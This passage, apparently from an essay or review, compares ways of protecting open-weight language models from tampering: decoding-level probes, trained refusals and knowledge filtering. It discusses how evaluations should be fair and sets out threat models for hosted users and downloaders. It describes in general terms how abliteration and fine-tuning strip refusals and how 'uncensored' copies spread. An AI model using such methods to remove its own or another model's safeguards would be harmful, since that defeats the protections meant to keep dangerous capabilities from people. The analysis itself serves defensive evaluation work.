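Every attack should get the same number of tries, and so should the unattacked model. In the bottom row of the table, the attacker had 96 edited models to choose from, while the top row allows a single plain request, so some of the difference comes from the extra tries rather than from abliteration.

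The judge should see only the text the model wrote and should not be told which attack produced it. Changing the judge can also affect the results more than the protection does. When Kuo and colleagues used their other judge and added fine-tuning to the attacker's options, TAR's benefit was 16 points instead of 58.

Finally, an attack's success rate means little unless we also know how much the defence degrades the model and what the attack requires. Tamirisa and colleagues note that overwriting the weights with noise would resist tampering perfectly, but this would make the model useless. TAR's low scores on general knowledge are a milder form of the same problem. The attacker needs money, time and skill, and the attack may also make the model's answers worse.

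No published study seems to compare decoding-level and weight-level safety on all these criteria, but existing results are enough to rank the two approaches for particular users.

### Hosted users and downloaders

A user of a hosted model can remove neither kind of safety, so the comparison depends on how well each works while it is running. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports the closest thing to a direct test. Its probe in the decoding loop stopped far more forced prefixes than training on recovery examples did, and held up better under fine-tuning. For hosted users, decoding-level safety therefore looks at least as strong as safety in the weights, and trained refusals are a useful second layer for whatever the probe misses. O'Brien and colleagues point out a special advantage of filtering knowledge in this setting. A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, so a provider could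 connect it to a restricted database for vetted biologists only.

For a casual downloader, who runs the file in an ordinary program and changes nothing, the order is reversed. Trained refusals work from the start, while decoding-level protection is usually absent unless the program includes it. The claim that safety travels with the model is most clearly right in this case, but only for the original file. It doesn't hold for the popular "uncensored" copies, for which Fafuła describes abliteration as the standard method. Once one capable person has made the edit, everyone else can use it for free. If restoring some filtered knowledge cost $50,000 and a thousand people used the resulting file, that would be $50 per person.

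A skilled user who downloads the model can discard the decoding loop and can also edit out trained refusals, as the results for all 21 models in TamperBench indicate. Trained refusals still offer some protection, because removing them takes some work and may slightly damage the model, but they delay this user only a matter of hours longer than safety in decoding does. Missing knowledge is the only protection here that could take such a user much more work to overcome. How much more depends on whether they can find good text to train the model on, or simply to paste into the prompt.
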